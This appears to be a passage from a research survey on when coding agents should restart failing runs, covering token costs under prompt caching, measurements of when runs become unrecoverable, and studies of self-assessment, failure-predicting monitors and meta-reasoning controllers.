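Because the harness resends the whole conversation at every step, a model whose conversation grows by 2,000 tokens per step reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 200,000 at the hundredth. A run of $n$ steps reads

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} 2{,}000\,t = 1{,}000\,n(n+1)$$

tokens. One run of 100 steps reads 10.1 million tokens, while two runs of 50 steps read 5.1 million between them. The same number of steps costs half as much because each new attempt starts with a short conversation.

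Prompt caching removes most of this difference. The provider stores its processing of the conversation so far, and charges much less when the next request begins with the same text. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) describes Anthropic's separate rates for ordinary input, output, cache writes and cache reads. According to *Don't Break the Cache* (2026), cached input cost a tenth of the normal price for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in January 2026. Anthropic now charges 2.5% of the normal price for Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI charges as little as 5%.

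Both plans in the example add 200,000 new tokens to the conversation, and the rest of the input is tokens the model rereads. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to write new tokens to a cache that lasts five minutes. At that rate, excluding the model's output, the costs are as follows, in millions of tokens at the normal input price.

| Price of cached input | One run of 100 steps | Two runs of 50 steps | Saving |
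|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | 10.1 | 5.1 | About 50% |
| 10% of normal | 1.24 | 0.74 | 40% |
| 2.5% of normal | 0.50 | 0.37 | 25% |

The charge for the model's output is about the same under both plans, so the saving on the whole bill is smaller still.

Real runs resemble this example. *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) examined 600 coding-agent runs and estimated that, with nearly ideal caching, 98.6% of their input would come from the cache. Ignoring the discount for cached input would overstate the cost about sevenfold. The number of steps explained 84% of the variation in cost between runs (on a logarithmic scale), while average tool output size explained only 4%. Even with the discount, rereading can account for much of a long run's cost. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that as contexts grew, cache reads rose from 13% to 53% of the total cost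 in one set of runs and from 30% to 73% in another. Cached input in those runs cost 5–10% of the normal price, so the shares would be lower at 2.5%.

Cost can be added to the restart rule. If a solved task is worth $w$, and continuing and restarting cost $c_V$ and $c_R$ from now on, the agent should restart when

$$wR - c_R > wV - c_V.$$

Over the next 60 steps, the agent at step 40 would read 8.46 million tokens if it continued and 3.66 million if it started over. At Fable 5.2's prices, which imply a normal input price of $8 per million tokens, restarting would save about $38 without caching but only about $1 with it. If the solution is worth $50, the $1 saving would offset a drop of about two percentage points in the chance of success, while the saving without caching would offset a drop of about 77 points.

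The discount applies only while the conversation is still cached. If the agent waits more than five minutes for a slow test and the cache expires, the provider has to process the whole conversation again at the cache-writing price, which for Fable 5.2 is 50 times the reading price. If the conversation is long, that one step is expensive. OpenAI also warns that staying in the same session doesn't guarantee a cache hit.

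Even where rereading the conversation uses many tokens, that justifies shortening the conversation but not discarding the code. At step 40, a context reset with a brief handoff note would save nearly as many tokens as a cold restart, and the agent would keep its diff and passing tests.

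## At what step is a failing run actually lost?

When a coding agent fails, the transcript usually contains an obvious sign, such as a failing test or an error message. The agent's chance of success may have collapsed well before that sign appears. If so, an agent that waits for the sign before starting over wastes steps that the new attempt could have used. Shen and colleagues looked for the collapse by measuring the continuation value, $V$, at many points in failed runs.

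### Resuming one run hundreds of times

Their agent was Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, running in a minimal harness with a budget of 100 steps. The researchers chose failed runs from the 21 of 150 tasks that the agent had solved in two to six of eight attempts. On a task that the agent never solves, $V$ is near zero from the start, so no step can lower it much.

To resume a run from step 25, for example, they started a fresh container and repeated the first 25 recorded commands, checking after each one that the output and the changed files matched the original. They dropped about a quarter of the runs because something differed, usually a random value that a command had printed. The agent then received its own conversation up to step 25 and continued with the remaining 75 steps. The model's output is partly random, so continuations from the same step can differ. The share of continuations that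 pass the hidden tests estimates $V$.

The researchers ran eight continuations from every fifth step up to step 50 and from every tenth step after that. Where the estimate fell by at least 25 points between neighboring tested steps, they also tested the steps in between. They then increased the sample to 32 continuations on each side of the largest drop. In total, they ran 15,576 continuations for the 47 failed runs, or about 331 per run.

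The drop at step $t$ is the value just before the step minus the value just after it. A failed run ends with a value of zero, so the drops add up to the value at the start:

$$\Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t), \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t = V(h_0).$$

The decisive step is the one with the largest drop in $V$. A loss is sudden if this step accounts for at least half of the total decline, and gradual otherwise (Shen and colleagues call these "cliffs" and "erosion"). Suppose $V$ falls from 0.6 to 0.5, then to 0.1 and finally to 0. The drop to 0.1 is decisive, and because it makes up two-thirds of the decline, the loss is sudden.

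The point of no return is the earliest tested step at which $V$ was below 15% with 95% confidence, provided the same held at every later tested step. A single success among 24 continuations from a step was enough to keep it from qualifying. The name is slightly too strong, since a run past this point may still have some chance of success. The measure also means little on very hard tasks, where a run can be past this point at step 0, as two of the 47 runs were.

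### Lost while still reading

Of the 47 losses, 17 were sudden and 30 were gradual. The decisive step came a median of 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 runs it came at or before the agent's first edit. Reads made up 81% of decisive steps, close to their 75% share of all steps, and edits made up 6%. The point of no return followed the decisive step by a median of two steps in sudden losses and 13 in gradual ones.

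In one sudden loss, the agent was fixing a bug in how Matplotlib, a Python plotting library, spaces the parts of a figure. At step 5 it read the SubFigure class, and 9 of 32 continuations from there succeeded. At step 6 it decided that a different class, GridSpec, must handle the spacing, and searched for it. None of the 32 continuations from that point succeeded. The agent didn't edit any code until step 23, and the first visible sign of failure came at step 31.

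In every continuation from step 6, the agent started from a conversation in which it had already settled on the wrong explanation, and it never abandoned that explanation. The search itself did no damage, and undoing edits would not have helped because the agent had not made any.

The exact step is less certain than these counts make it appear. The researchers resumed ten of the runs with the full 100-step budget restored, using eight continuations per point. In the Matplotlib run, the largest drop moved to step 41. The agent may have had some chance of recovering with more steps, or the smaller sample may have been misleading. The decisive step stayed within three steps of its original place in six of the ten runs and moved later in the other four, so some early losses were partly due to a shortage of steps. In simulations based on the measured curves, the full procedure found the exact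 decisive step only 28% of the time and came within three steps of it 47% of the time.

Human-reviewed labels also show runs going wrong well before the failure is visible. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,184 failed runs by seven models on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people reviewed each run and settled the final labels. In half the runs, the decisive error came by step 7. Half had become unrecoverable by about step 12, and half showed no outward sign of failure until about step 16. These labels are judgments made in hindsight, and "unrecoverable" means only that the agent didn't recover. Both reviewers started from the same draft, which may have made them agree more often. Still, the study covers many more models than Shen and colleagues tested.

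Most of the failed runs in Shen and colleagues' original 1,200 may have been lost from the start, because this agent had little chance of solving the task. About 380 runs failed, 224 of them on tasks that the agent never solved in eight attempts. Only 84 of the failures came from the 21 tasks used for the curves. Neither study implies that most failures begin with a single wrong turn.

### What a well-timed restart is worth

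Of the 47 runs, 30 had a restart point, defined here as the first step where $R$ exceeded $V$ by at least 10 points. On these tasks, a random run succeeds 44% of the time. Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting the failing runs at their restart points would raise this to 57%, compared with 53% if the restart waited until the point of no return.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that nobody restarts a run that was going to succeed, which the researchers couldn't test because they had no curves for successful runs. In 13 of the 30 runs, the restart point is step 0, where continuing and restarting are the same thing, so any measured difference between $V$ and $R$ is chance. The calculation still gives each of these failed runs a second full attempt. The figures for individual runs imply that about two-fifths of the 13-point gain comes from these second attempts.

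The researchers also restarted the agent eight times for each of the 30 runs. Of these 240 attempts, 39% succeeded, compared with a predicted 45% for restarting and an estimated 26% for continuing. This is better evidence than the calculation because $V$ already includes the continuations that would have recovered.

Separating the restarts at step 0 from the rest makes the result clearer.

| Restart point | Runs | Fresh attempts that succeeded | Estimated success if continued |
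|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 13 | 27 of 104 (26%) | 27% |
| Later, at step 13 on average | 17 | 66 of 136 (49%) | 25% |

Restarting at step 0 gained nothing, as expected, but restarting at later steps nearly doubled the chance of success. The true advantage is probably somewhat smaller, because the researchers picked points where their estimates of $V$ happened to be low. In the most striking case, a run on the machine-learning library scikit-learn had a $V$ of zero at step 19, but seven of eight fresh attempts succeeded.

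Estimates of $R$ can mislead too. The agent had solved one Django task in two of its eight original attempts, which suggested that a fresh attempt would succeed a quarter of the time. Three failed runs on that task had restart points at step 0, and all 24 of their restarts failed.

Restarts did much better here than in Srinivasan and colleagues' study, probably because they came early in a large budget and after hundreds of measurements of the run.

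The gain also depends on the agent. Shen and colleagues repeated the study with the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, which solved 34% of its original runs, compared with 68% for the first agent. Its losses looked similar, with 20 sudden and 40 gradual, and the median decisive step came 27% of the way through. But the calculated gain from restarting at the restart point fell to 5 points, because this agent seldom succeeds quickly from a fresh start. More than half of its continuations also ran out of steps, so its curves don't clearly separate wrong turns from a lack of time.

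### First mistakes, according to AI judges

Measuring $V$ this way takes far too much compute for everyday use. Having another model read the transcript and mark the first mistake would take less, and several benchmarks also define where a run went wrong this way. Shen and colleagues gave the 47 failed runs and 10 successful ones to four OpenAI models without revealing the outcomes. They then calculated what would happen if the agent restarted at the first mistake each model marked.

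| Judge | Successful runs flagged | Change in expected success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8 of 10 | −4 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 of 10 | −7 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 10 | −8 points |
| o3 | 3 of 10 | −3 points |

Only 7 of the judges' 188 answers on failed runs named the decisive step. The researchers also measured $V$ just before and after 95 of the steps that judges had marked, and it didn't fall at 64 of them. With as few as 16 continuations on each side, these measurements could easily miss a real drop of 10 points. Large drops should have shown up, but only four of the steps had a measured drop of 20 points or more.

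In the Matplotlib run, three of the four judges chose step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full, and the fourth, o3, chose step 49, where a test run passed. In the scikit-learn run, where fresh attempts did much better, none of the four judges found a mistake.

However, choosing the wrong step is not the main reason that restarting on a judge's label loses. Among failed runs only, restarting at GPT-6.1 Sol's labels would rescue 32%, slightly more than the 29% rescued at the measured restart points. This is partly because the judge marked a mistake in 46 runs, while only 30 had a restart point. Restarting every failed run at step 10 would rescue 37%. If someone already knew that a run would fail, they could restart it at almost any early step.

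The judges do worse because they would also restart runs that were about to succeed. The calculation counts this error against them but assumes that a rule based on measured $V$ never makes it, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges. Even so, nobody knows in advance which runs will fail, and a judge that flags eight of ten successful runs does little to identify the failing ones.

More cautious readers raise fewer false alarms but don't reliably find the step where $V$ falls. A person with a software-engineering background flagged only one of the ten successful runs, but $V$ didn't fall at five of the ten steps tested from their labels. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same instructions, flagged none of the successful runs, but $V$ didn't fall at nine of the twelve steps tested from its labels.

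A judge's label may be more useful for returning to an earlier step instead of starting over. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that operates a desktop computer with mouse and keyboard. They had a model mark the first error in each failed run, then let the agent resume from just before that step. This worked better than a full reset, especially when the agent had only a few retries. But resuming from a randomly chosen earlier step also worked better than a full reset, so much of the benefit may come from keeping early progress, whether or not the label is accurate. The experiment used only failed runs, so the model couldn't do harm by flagging an error in a successful one.

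### The right function and the wrong patch

A much larger study suggests that stronger coding agents often edit the right code even in runs they lose, which we might not expect if runs are usually lost before the first edit. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 16,758 runs by seven models in three harnesses. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and from PolyBench Verified, which has 382 issues in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript.

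They compared each run with the reference patch, the change that the project's own developers made. For every failed run, they checked whether the agent had opened at least half of the files in that patch, seen at least half of its functions and edited at least half of them. They then sorted the failures by the first check that each run didn't meet. The table gives the results for one of the harnesses, SWE-Agent, as percentages of failed runs.

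| How far the failed run got | GPT-5, SWE-bench | All models, SWE-bench | GPT-5, PolyBench | All models, PolyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't open the right files | 6.7 | 19.3 | 18.8 | 47.0 |
| Opened them but missed the right functions | 4.3 | 9.0 | 41.3 | 25.0 |
| Saw the functions but edited elsewhere | 20.9 | 14.8 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Edited the right functions, but the patch was wrong | 68.1 | 56.9 | 31.2 | 19.3 |

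On SWE-bench Verified, the five stronger models edited the right functions in 61–69% of their failed runs in two of the three harnesses. The pattern was less consistent in the third, where agents work only through shell commands. But on PolyBench, most failing agents never edited the right functions.

A failed run counted as editing "the right functions" even if the agent edited only half of them. Kim and colleagues sorted 914 of these failures into types and labeled 17.6% "wrong function in file", which is hard to reconcile with counting them as edits to the right functions. The true share of failures in the right place may therefore be lower than reported.

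Still, both studies can be right, because they measure different things. Kim and colleagues recorded where in the code the agent worked, while Shen and colleagues measured when its chance of success fell. An agent might misunderstand a bug at step 10 and then, at step 40, edit exactly the function that needs changing, but with a fix for the wrong cause. Its $V$ would have fallen at step 10, and it would still count as a failure in the right function. About a third of the 914 failures fit this description, with an edit in the right place and the wrong logic. (The Matplotlib run is probably not one of them, since the agent went looking in the wrong class.)

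This explanation is plausible but untested, since nobody has applied both methods to the same runs. The two groups of failures also differ, because Kim and colleagues included tasks that an agent may never solve, while Shen and colleagues left them out. On those tasks, a model might find the right function but be unable to write the fix.

Some runs are lost late. In 12 of the 47 runs that Shen and colleagues measured, the decisive step came after the first edit. In one Django run, the agent first edited the code at step 24. Its chance of success stayed fairly steady until step 50, when it fell below the point of no return in a single step.

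### Correct patches that agents undid

Kim and colleagues found that agents often reach the right code, then overwrite their own progress or keep changing the code without settling on a fix. They call this "coherence collapse", and it was the most common type among the 914 failures, at 39.7%.

Most of these cases were "thrashing", in which the agent made at least three edits to the right file but none survived in the final patch. On one Django issue about reading dates, GPT-5 edited the right function twice. Its next two edits failed because the text it was trying to replace was no longer there, and its final patch changed an unrelated file.

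In 97 cases, the agent made an edit that closely resembled the reference patch, then overwrote or spoiled it, typically within about six steps. Five of these edits matched the patch exactly apart from spacing, and all five passed the full set of hidden tests when Kim and colleagues submitted them separately. Another 25 were close matches, but the researchers couldn't test them reliably.

One of the five was Qwen3-32B's run on another Django issue, where the fix was to apply a length check only when a text field has a maximum length. At step 34, the agent wrote the correct fix. Fourteen steps later, it tried to make the same fix again by replacing a larger block of code, and accidentally deleted a neighboring line that the field needed. Its final patch contained only a script for reproducing the original bug.

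Losing a provably correct patch seems to be rare. The five cases make up about 0.3% of the 1,607 SWE-Agent failures that Kim and colleagues could classify on SWE-bench Verified, and adding all 25 close matches would bring the share to just under 2%. The true share could be higher, because a correct patch that differs from the reference wouldn't count. These cases also don't show agents deliberately starting over. In the Django run, the agent destroyed its fix by accident while trying to improve it.

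Long runs don't fully explain the failures. Spoiled patches made up about 10–11% of failures whether runs were short or long. Thrashing rose from 10.5% in the shortest quarter of runs to 52.9% in the longest, but part of that rise follows from the definition, since a longer run has more chances to make three edits.

At step 34 of the Django run, the agent's best move was to stop. Jain and Vedam would have counted the run as a success at that point. $V$ is stricter because it accounts for the chance that the agent will ruin a correct patch before submitting it. A run can have a low $V$ even when the right code is already on disk, and a cold restart would then throw away a finished solution.

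## Can the agent or a monitor tell in time that a run should be abandoned?

Nobody can resume a live run hundreds of times to measure $V$, so an agent or a monitor has to estimate the chance of success from the run so far. These estimates should be calibrated, meaning that among runs given a 30% chance, about 30% succeed. An overconfident agent will use the rest of its budget on runs that are already lost, and an underconfident one will discard good work.

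An agent that solves 30% of its tasks would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every run a 30% chance of success, but those estimates wouldn't help decide which runs to abandon. The estimates also have to distinguish runs that will succeed from runs that will fail. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

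A monitor can have a high AUROC and still be no help in deciding when to restart. Suppose an agent attempts two tasks equally often and succeeds in 90% of attempts at one and 10% at the other. A monitor that always estimates a 90% chance of success for the first task and 10% for the second is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.90. Its estimates can help the agent decide which tasks to skip, but because they are the same for every attempt at a task, they can't identify an attempt that is going worse than a fresh one would.

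### How agents rate their own runs

Agents tend to be overconfident about their own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark than SWE-bench Verified. A second copy of each model estimated the chance of success before the attempt, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished patch.

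| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate at 25% of the run | At 50% | At 75% | After seeing the patch | AUROC at 25% and at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 0.53, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 0.49, 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 0.62, 0.52 |

The models' estimated chances of success fell as the runs went on, but by similar amounts in successful and failed runs. Claude's estimates fell slightly more in the runs that succeeded. Its average estimate moved much closer to its true success rate, while its AUROC dropped almost to chance. A drop in confidence partway through a run is therefore a poor reason to abandon it, at least for these models. With only 100 tasks per model, small differences in AUROC may be noise.

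Asking the second copy to look for bugs in the finished patch made it less overconfident. The calibration error, the average gap between estimated and actual success rates, fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates fell about equally for good and bad patches, so subtracting a constant from every estimate would have worked about as well. For the other two models, they fell more for bad patches, but the samples were too small to be sure.

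Reasoning before answering doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that reasoning models were no better than other models at predicting their success or updating their estimates during multi-step tasks.

An agent could instead forecast how much budget it still needs. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BAGEN* with five models on a box-pushing puzzle, search questions, SWE-bench issues and a simulated warehouse. They recorded each run, then replayed it and asked the same model at every turn to either estimate a range for the budget still needed or declare success impossible. The questions came after the run had ended, so the answers couldn't affect it.

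The forecasts were too optimistic in all 20 combinations of model and setting. When the true cost fell outside the forecast range, it was more often above it. In successful SWE-bench runs, GPT-5.2 Instant's ranges contained the true remaining cost 44.3% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7's 30.3% and Qwen3 235B's 6.5%. In failed runs, the models still called success feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was gone. That share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the budget.

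Acting on these judgments could still save compute. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping at the first "impossible" would save 28% (Opus) to 64% (GPT-5.2 Instant) of the tokens in failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points. The savings can be large even though most answers in failing runs are still "feasible", probably because a single "impossible" ends the run. The same rule makes false alarms more likely in long runs. The models wrongly answered "impossible" at 2.2–6.6% of the points tested in successful runs, and in a run with 20 turns a model has about 20 chances to make that mistake.

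Training can calibrate an agent's confidence without teaching it when to restart. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state its confidence at every step of household chores in ALFWorld. The training rewarded confidence that matched the final outcome. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent solved about as many tasks as before. Much of the improvement came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds, since its average confidence fell from about 48% to between 8% and 16%.

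The trained agent also recognized earlier which tasks it would fail, but it didn't get better at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Its AUROC for telling them apart in the first three steps was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after, depending on the reward. In another text game, TextWorld, this ability improved, but only in the first few steps.

Hathidara also tested a rule that ignores the agent's confidence and treats failure as more likely the more steps the agent has taken. Over whole ALFWorld runs, this rule predicted failure at least as well as the trained agent's confidence did, so any monitor has to be compared with it.

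### A monitor that reads the last eight steps

In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for FailFast, a monitor built on a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. It watched a 27-billion-parameter agent, Qwen3.6-27B. They collected 11 runs of at most 100 steps on each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, then trained the monitor on 350 of the issues and kept 100 for testing.

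FailFast reads the issue and the agent's last eight steps, including its thoughts, commands and their output, plus the most recent step that changed the code. It has no access to the hidden tests. From this text, it estimates whether the run will succeed and what share of the target tests, those that fail before the fix and must pass after it, would pass with the current code.

To train the progress estimate, Wang and colleagues replayed the recorded commands and ran the hidden tests on the unfinished code. This gives the monitor information about partial progress that the final outcome leaves out, since a run that fixed most of the tests can still be recorded only as a failure. They also trained the monitor to rank successful runs above failed runs on the same issue at a similar stage, which is close to the comparison needed to decide whether to restart.

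During a run, FailFast combines its estimates into a probability of failure:

$$p_{\text{fail}} = \sigma(w_1 v + w_2 g + w_3 \varphi + b).$$

Here $v$ is the calibrated estimate of the outcome, $g$ is the estimated test progress, and $\varphi$ is the share of the 100 steps already used. The weights $w_1$, $w_2$, $w_3$ and the constant $b$ are fitted to data, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. If $p_{\text{fail}}$ passes a threshold, that step counts as a vote to stop. The monitor raises an alarm after a set number of votes, either in total or in a row. It stays off for the first 20 steps, when its estimates are too noisy.

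Whoever deploys the monitor picks a target false-positive rate. The researchers then searched for the threshold and vote count that caught the most failing runs without exceeding that rate.

They compared FailFast with two other ways of stopping runs. The step-count baseline uses only the number of steps a run has taken so far. AgentStop, an earlier monitor that they adapted to check every step, uses the probabilities the agent's model assigns to its own tokens, along with token counts and repeated steps. Of the 500 test runs, 333 succeeded and 167 failed. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

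| Target false-positive rate | Method | Failing runs stopped | Successful runs stopped | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | FailFast | 51 (30.5%) | 16 | 20.4% |
| 5% | AgentStop | 35 (21.0%) | 16 | 12.5% |
| 5% | Step count | 33 (19.8%) | 16 | 11.4% |
| 25% | FailFast | 114 (68.3%) | 80 | 49.0% |
| 25% | AgentStop | 91 (54.5%) | 83 | 37.2% |
| 25% | Step count | 85 (50.9%) | 79 | 33.7% |

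Stopping runs saves compute but can't raise success by itself. If nobody retries the stopped runs, FailFast lowers the success rate from 66.6% to 63.4% at the 5% target and to 50.6% at the 25% target. At the 25% target, 80 of its 194 alarms (41%) stopped runs that would have succeeded. By the same accounting as the alarm-gain formula, restarts after those alarms raise success only if more than 41% of them succeed. At the 5% target, the threshold is 24%. Wang and colleagues raised success to 71.8% by following each alarm with a retry that could reuse the old edits, but the retries used more tokens than the alarms had saved.

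The step-count baseline does fairly well because failing runs tend to be longer. FailFast catches more of them, and catches them sooner, at the same false-alarm rate. On runs by the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, both methods stopped 34.7% of failing runs at the 5% target, but FailFast saved 15.7% of tokens, compared with 10.9% for the step count.

FailFast probably detects, in part, how difficult the issue is. At a 15% target, it caught 58.1% of Qwen3.6-27B's failing runs, while a version that couldn't see the recent steps caught 44.9%, so watching the run helps. But signs that an issue is hard don't help much in deciding whether to restart.

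FailFast's alarms may also come late. In the Matplotlib run that Shen and colleagues measured, which used the same agent model, the agent had almost no chance of succeeding after step 6. FailFast would have stayed off until step 20, though an alarm then would have left plenty of budget for a new attempt.

The same monitor, used without retraining, worked less well on Gemini 3 Flash, a closed model. At the 5% target, it caught 22.7% of failing runs and saved 16.0% of tokens, compared with 17.8% and 12.0% for the step count. At the 25% target, more than half of its alarms were for runs that would have succeeded.

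All of these results come from one benchmark and one harness. The researchers also chose the thresholds using the test runs, so the false-positive rates match their targets partly by design. A check that chose thresholds without using the test runs gave nearly the same performance, but it used the same benchmark. On unfamiliar projects, a monitor with a 5% false-positive target might stop many more than 5% of good runs.

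### What a model's activations reveal

A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, may reveal a failing run before its behavior does. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (*Doomed from the Start*, 2026) tested this with three small open models. The models played TextCraft, a crafting game, for up to 20 rounds and shopped in WebShop, a simulated online store, for up to 10.

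After each of the first six rounds, a probe (a simple linear classifier) used the activations at the end of the agent's latest action to estimate the chance of failure. Each round had its own probe and threshold, and the run ended if the estimate passed the threshold.

False alarms add up when a run is checked more than once. If two checks each pass 98% of the runs that would succeed, together they may pass as few as 96%, because they may stop different runs. Ruan and colleagues therefore tried 46,656 combinations of strict and lenient checks and chose the one that saved the most tokens while keeping a target share of all the runs that would have succeeded.

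The method saved between 24.7% and 60.2% of generated tokens with a 90% target, and between 13.6% and 45.0% with a 95% target, depending on the model and the game. Probes that read activations did better than a classifier that used only signs such as token counts and error messages. For Qwen3-1.7B in the store, at the 95% target, the probes saved 41.6% of tokens and the classifier saved 9.9%. But those signs were crude, and the study didn't test a monitor that reads the text of a run, as FailFast does.

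The method includes an optional statistical guarantee on the share of successful runs it keeps. After choosing the thresholds, the researchers freeze them and apply them to a new sample of runs. They count how many of the successful runs pass every check, then calculate a lower bound on the true share with 95% confidence. If the bound is below the target, the system stops no runs.

A strict promise needs a lot of data. Even if the checks stop none of the $n$ successful runs in the new sample, the highest share $\rho$ that the researchers can guarantee is

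$$\rho = 0.05^{1/n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln \rho}.$$

A guarantee of 90% requires at least 29 successful runs, 95% requires 59, and 99% requires 299. If the checks stop any of these runs, the sample has to be larger.

The guarantee covers the average share of successes kept across runs like those in the sample. It no longer holds if the tasks or the model change, and it doesn't cover token savings. It also doesn't apply to any particular task, so the lost successes could all come from the same kind of problem. Even if 90% of successes are kept, an agent with a 60% success rate drops to 54%. The savings reported above come from a version that used a safety margin instead of this guarantee, although the share of successes it kept was close to the target in every setting.

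The early signal may mainly reflect how hard the task is for the model, rather than how the attempt is going. In TextCraft, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.86 after a single round, but that figure compares runs across different tasks. Ruan and colleagues didn't test retries, so the results show that activations can help save compute, but not that they can help decide when an agent should start over. Outside developers also can't use the method on most closed models, because the companies that run them don't share activations.

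### Good judgment and bad advice

A monitor can also try to rescue a run instead of ending it. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic model that predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it hadn't seen. When the critic predicted failure, the harness either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the conversation.

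On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the interventions lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to between 35% and 39%. GLM-4.7 lost at most about four percentage points. The critic predicted failure well for both models, so its accuracy doesn't explain the difference. MiniMax recovered from few of the interventions, and they often made it fail when it had been on course to succeed.

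As with restarts after an alarm, the interventions help only if they rescue more runs than they ruin. In a pilot with 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen3-8B failed 89% of the time. The interventions rescued about 12% of failing runs and ruined about 56% of successful ones, so the predicted gain in success rate was about 4.5 percentage points. In the full test on 202 tasks, the most reliable gain was 2.8 points. At the pilot's rates, the success rate of an agent that fails half the time would drop by 22 points. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a pilot before letting any critic intervene, which seems wise.

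Advice can also be harmless but not worth giving. *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (Vats, 2026) tested a controller that could intervene while a Claude Sonnet 5.5 agent worked on 21 tasks from Terminal-Bench. The harness consulted the controller after repeated failures, after repeated commands or outputs, every ten steps, and whenever the agent asked to finish. The controller could let the agent continue, abandon the run, or add a fixed message telling the agent to investigate, recover or verify its work.

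The main controller was Jev 1.13, a cheap model that chooses from a list of options and gives a probability for each. Vats compared it with simple rules, with Claude Haiku 5.5, and with a placebo that chose at random, with the same frequencies as Jev in earlier trials. Each version made 63 attempts.

| Controller | Attempts that passed | Cost per attempt | Requests to verify, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
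| None | 73.0% | $0.177 | None |
| Placebo | 71.4% | $0.156 | 0.33 |
| Jev | 73.0% | $0.206 | 0.51 |
| Rules | 73.0% | $0.191 | 0.92 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 76.2% | $0.213 | 1.30 |

The differences in success could easily be due to chance. Jev raised the cost by 19%, averaged across tasks, even though consulting it cost almost nothing. The placebo didn't raise the cost, so the extra spending came from Jev's advice and not from the interruptions.

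When Vats replayed 53 moments at which an unassisted agent had tried to end its run, Jev separated finished work from unfinished work with an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rules and 0.60 for Haiku. But Jev was badly calibrated, giving these runs an average 50% chance of being complete when 87% of them passed. It would have triggered verification 29 times, including 23 when the work was already correct.

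Better calibration would have led to fewer of these requests, but they might still not have been worthwhile, since even the runs that Jev doubted passed 79% of the time. More than half of the extra cost arose before any request to verify, probably because Jev's other messages led to longer runs.

The larger missed opportunity was to stop runs early when the agent never requested to finish. Of the 17 failures without a controller, 10 ended at a time or spending limit, and stopping them sooner would have saved money. But no controller abandoned any of the 315 attempts. On one task, all 15 attempts ran until they hit a limit. Jev was good at judging whether finished work was correct, but its estimates of whether a run was hopeless were barely better than chance (AUROC 0.55).

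### Controllers that can continue, restart or stop

The agents' own "impossible" answers, FailFast and the activation probes save compute but lower success somewhat, while advice has mostly failed to raise success. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) did raise it, using a controller that decides what work to do next and delegates it. They call this meta-reasoning, or reasoning about how to use the model's own computation.

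The controller works in cycles of four stages. First, it updates a short account of the run and judges the latest results. Second, it proposes several next moves without being told the remaining budget, so that it doesn't rule out resource-intensive ideas too soon. Third, it picks a move, taking the remaining budget into account. Fourth, it either stops and submits an earlier result or assigns the work to one or more workers, choosing which earlier results each of them sees.

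At step 40 of the running example, such a controller could send a worker the diff and ask for a third fix. It could also give another worker only the original task, which amounts to a cold restart. Earlier results stay saved either way, so the controller can return to one if the new attempt goes badly.

Dahal and colleagues compared this design with direct control, in which the same model directs the same workers but makes each decision in a single call, with the whole history in its context. The four-stage controller scored higher in all 12 combinations of three models and four benchmarks. In ProgramBench, one of the benchmarks, the agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. With GPT-5.5, the controller passed an average of 71.5% of the hidden tests, compared with 63.7% for direct control and 58.0% for Codex. With Claude Opus 4.8, it passed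 67.2%, compared with 65.3% for direct control and 65.5% for Claude Code.

The four-stage controller made these gains while using more compute. On ProgramBench, it used roughly 89% or more of its budget of 1,200 model calls with every model, while direct control with GPT-5.5 used only about 18%. GPT-5.5 also stopped early in the AutoLab runs that Zheng and colleagues studied. Some of the controller's advantage may therefore come from not stopping too soon, but this can't be the whole explanation, because direct control with Opus doubled its calls as its budget grew and gained less than three points.

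The controller also judged finished work better than the workers did. On mathematical proofs by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the controller's verdicts had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.55 for the workers' confidence in their own proofs. The gap was smaller for the other two models. However, it is probably harder to tell whether half-finished work will succeed.

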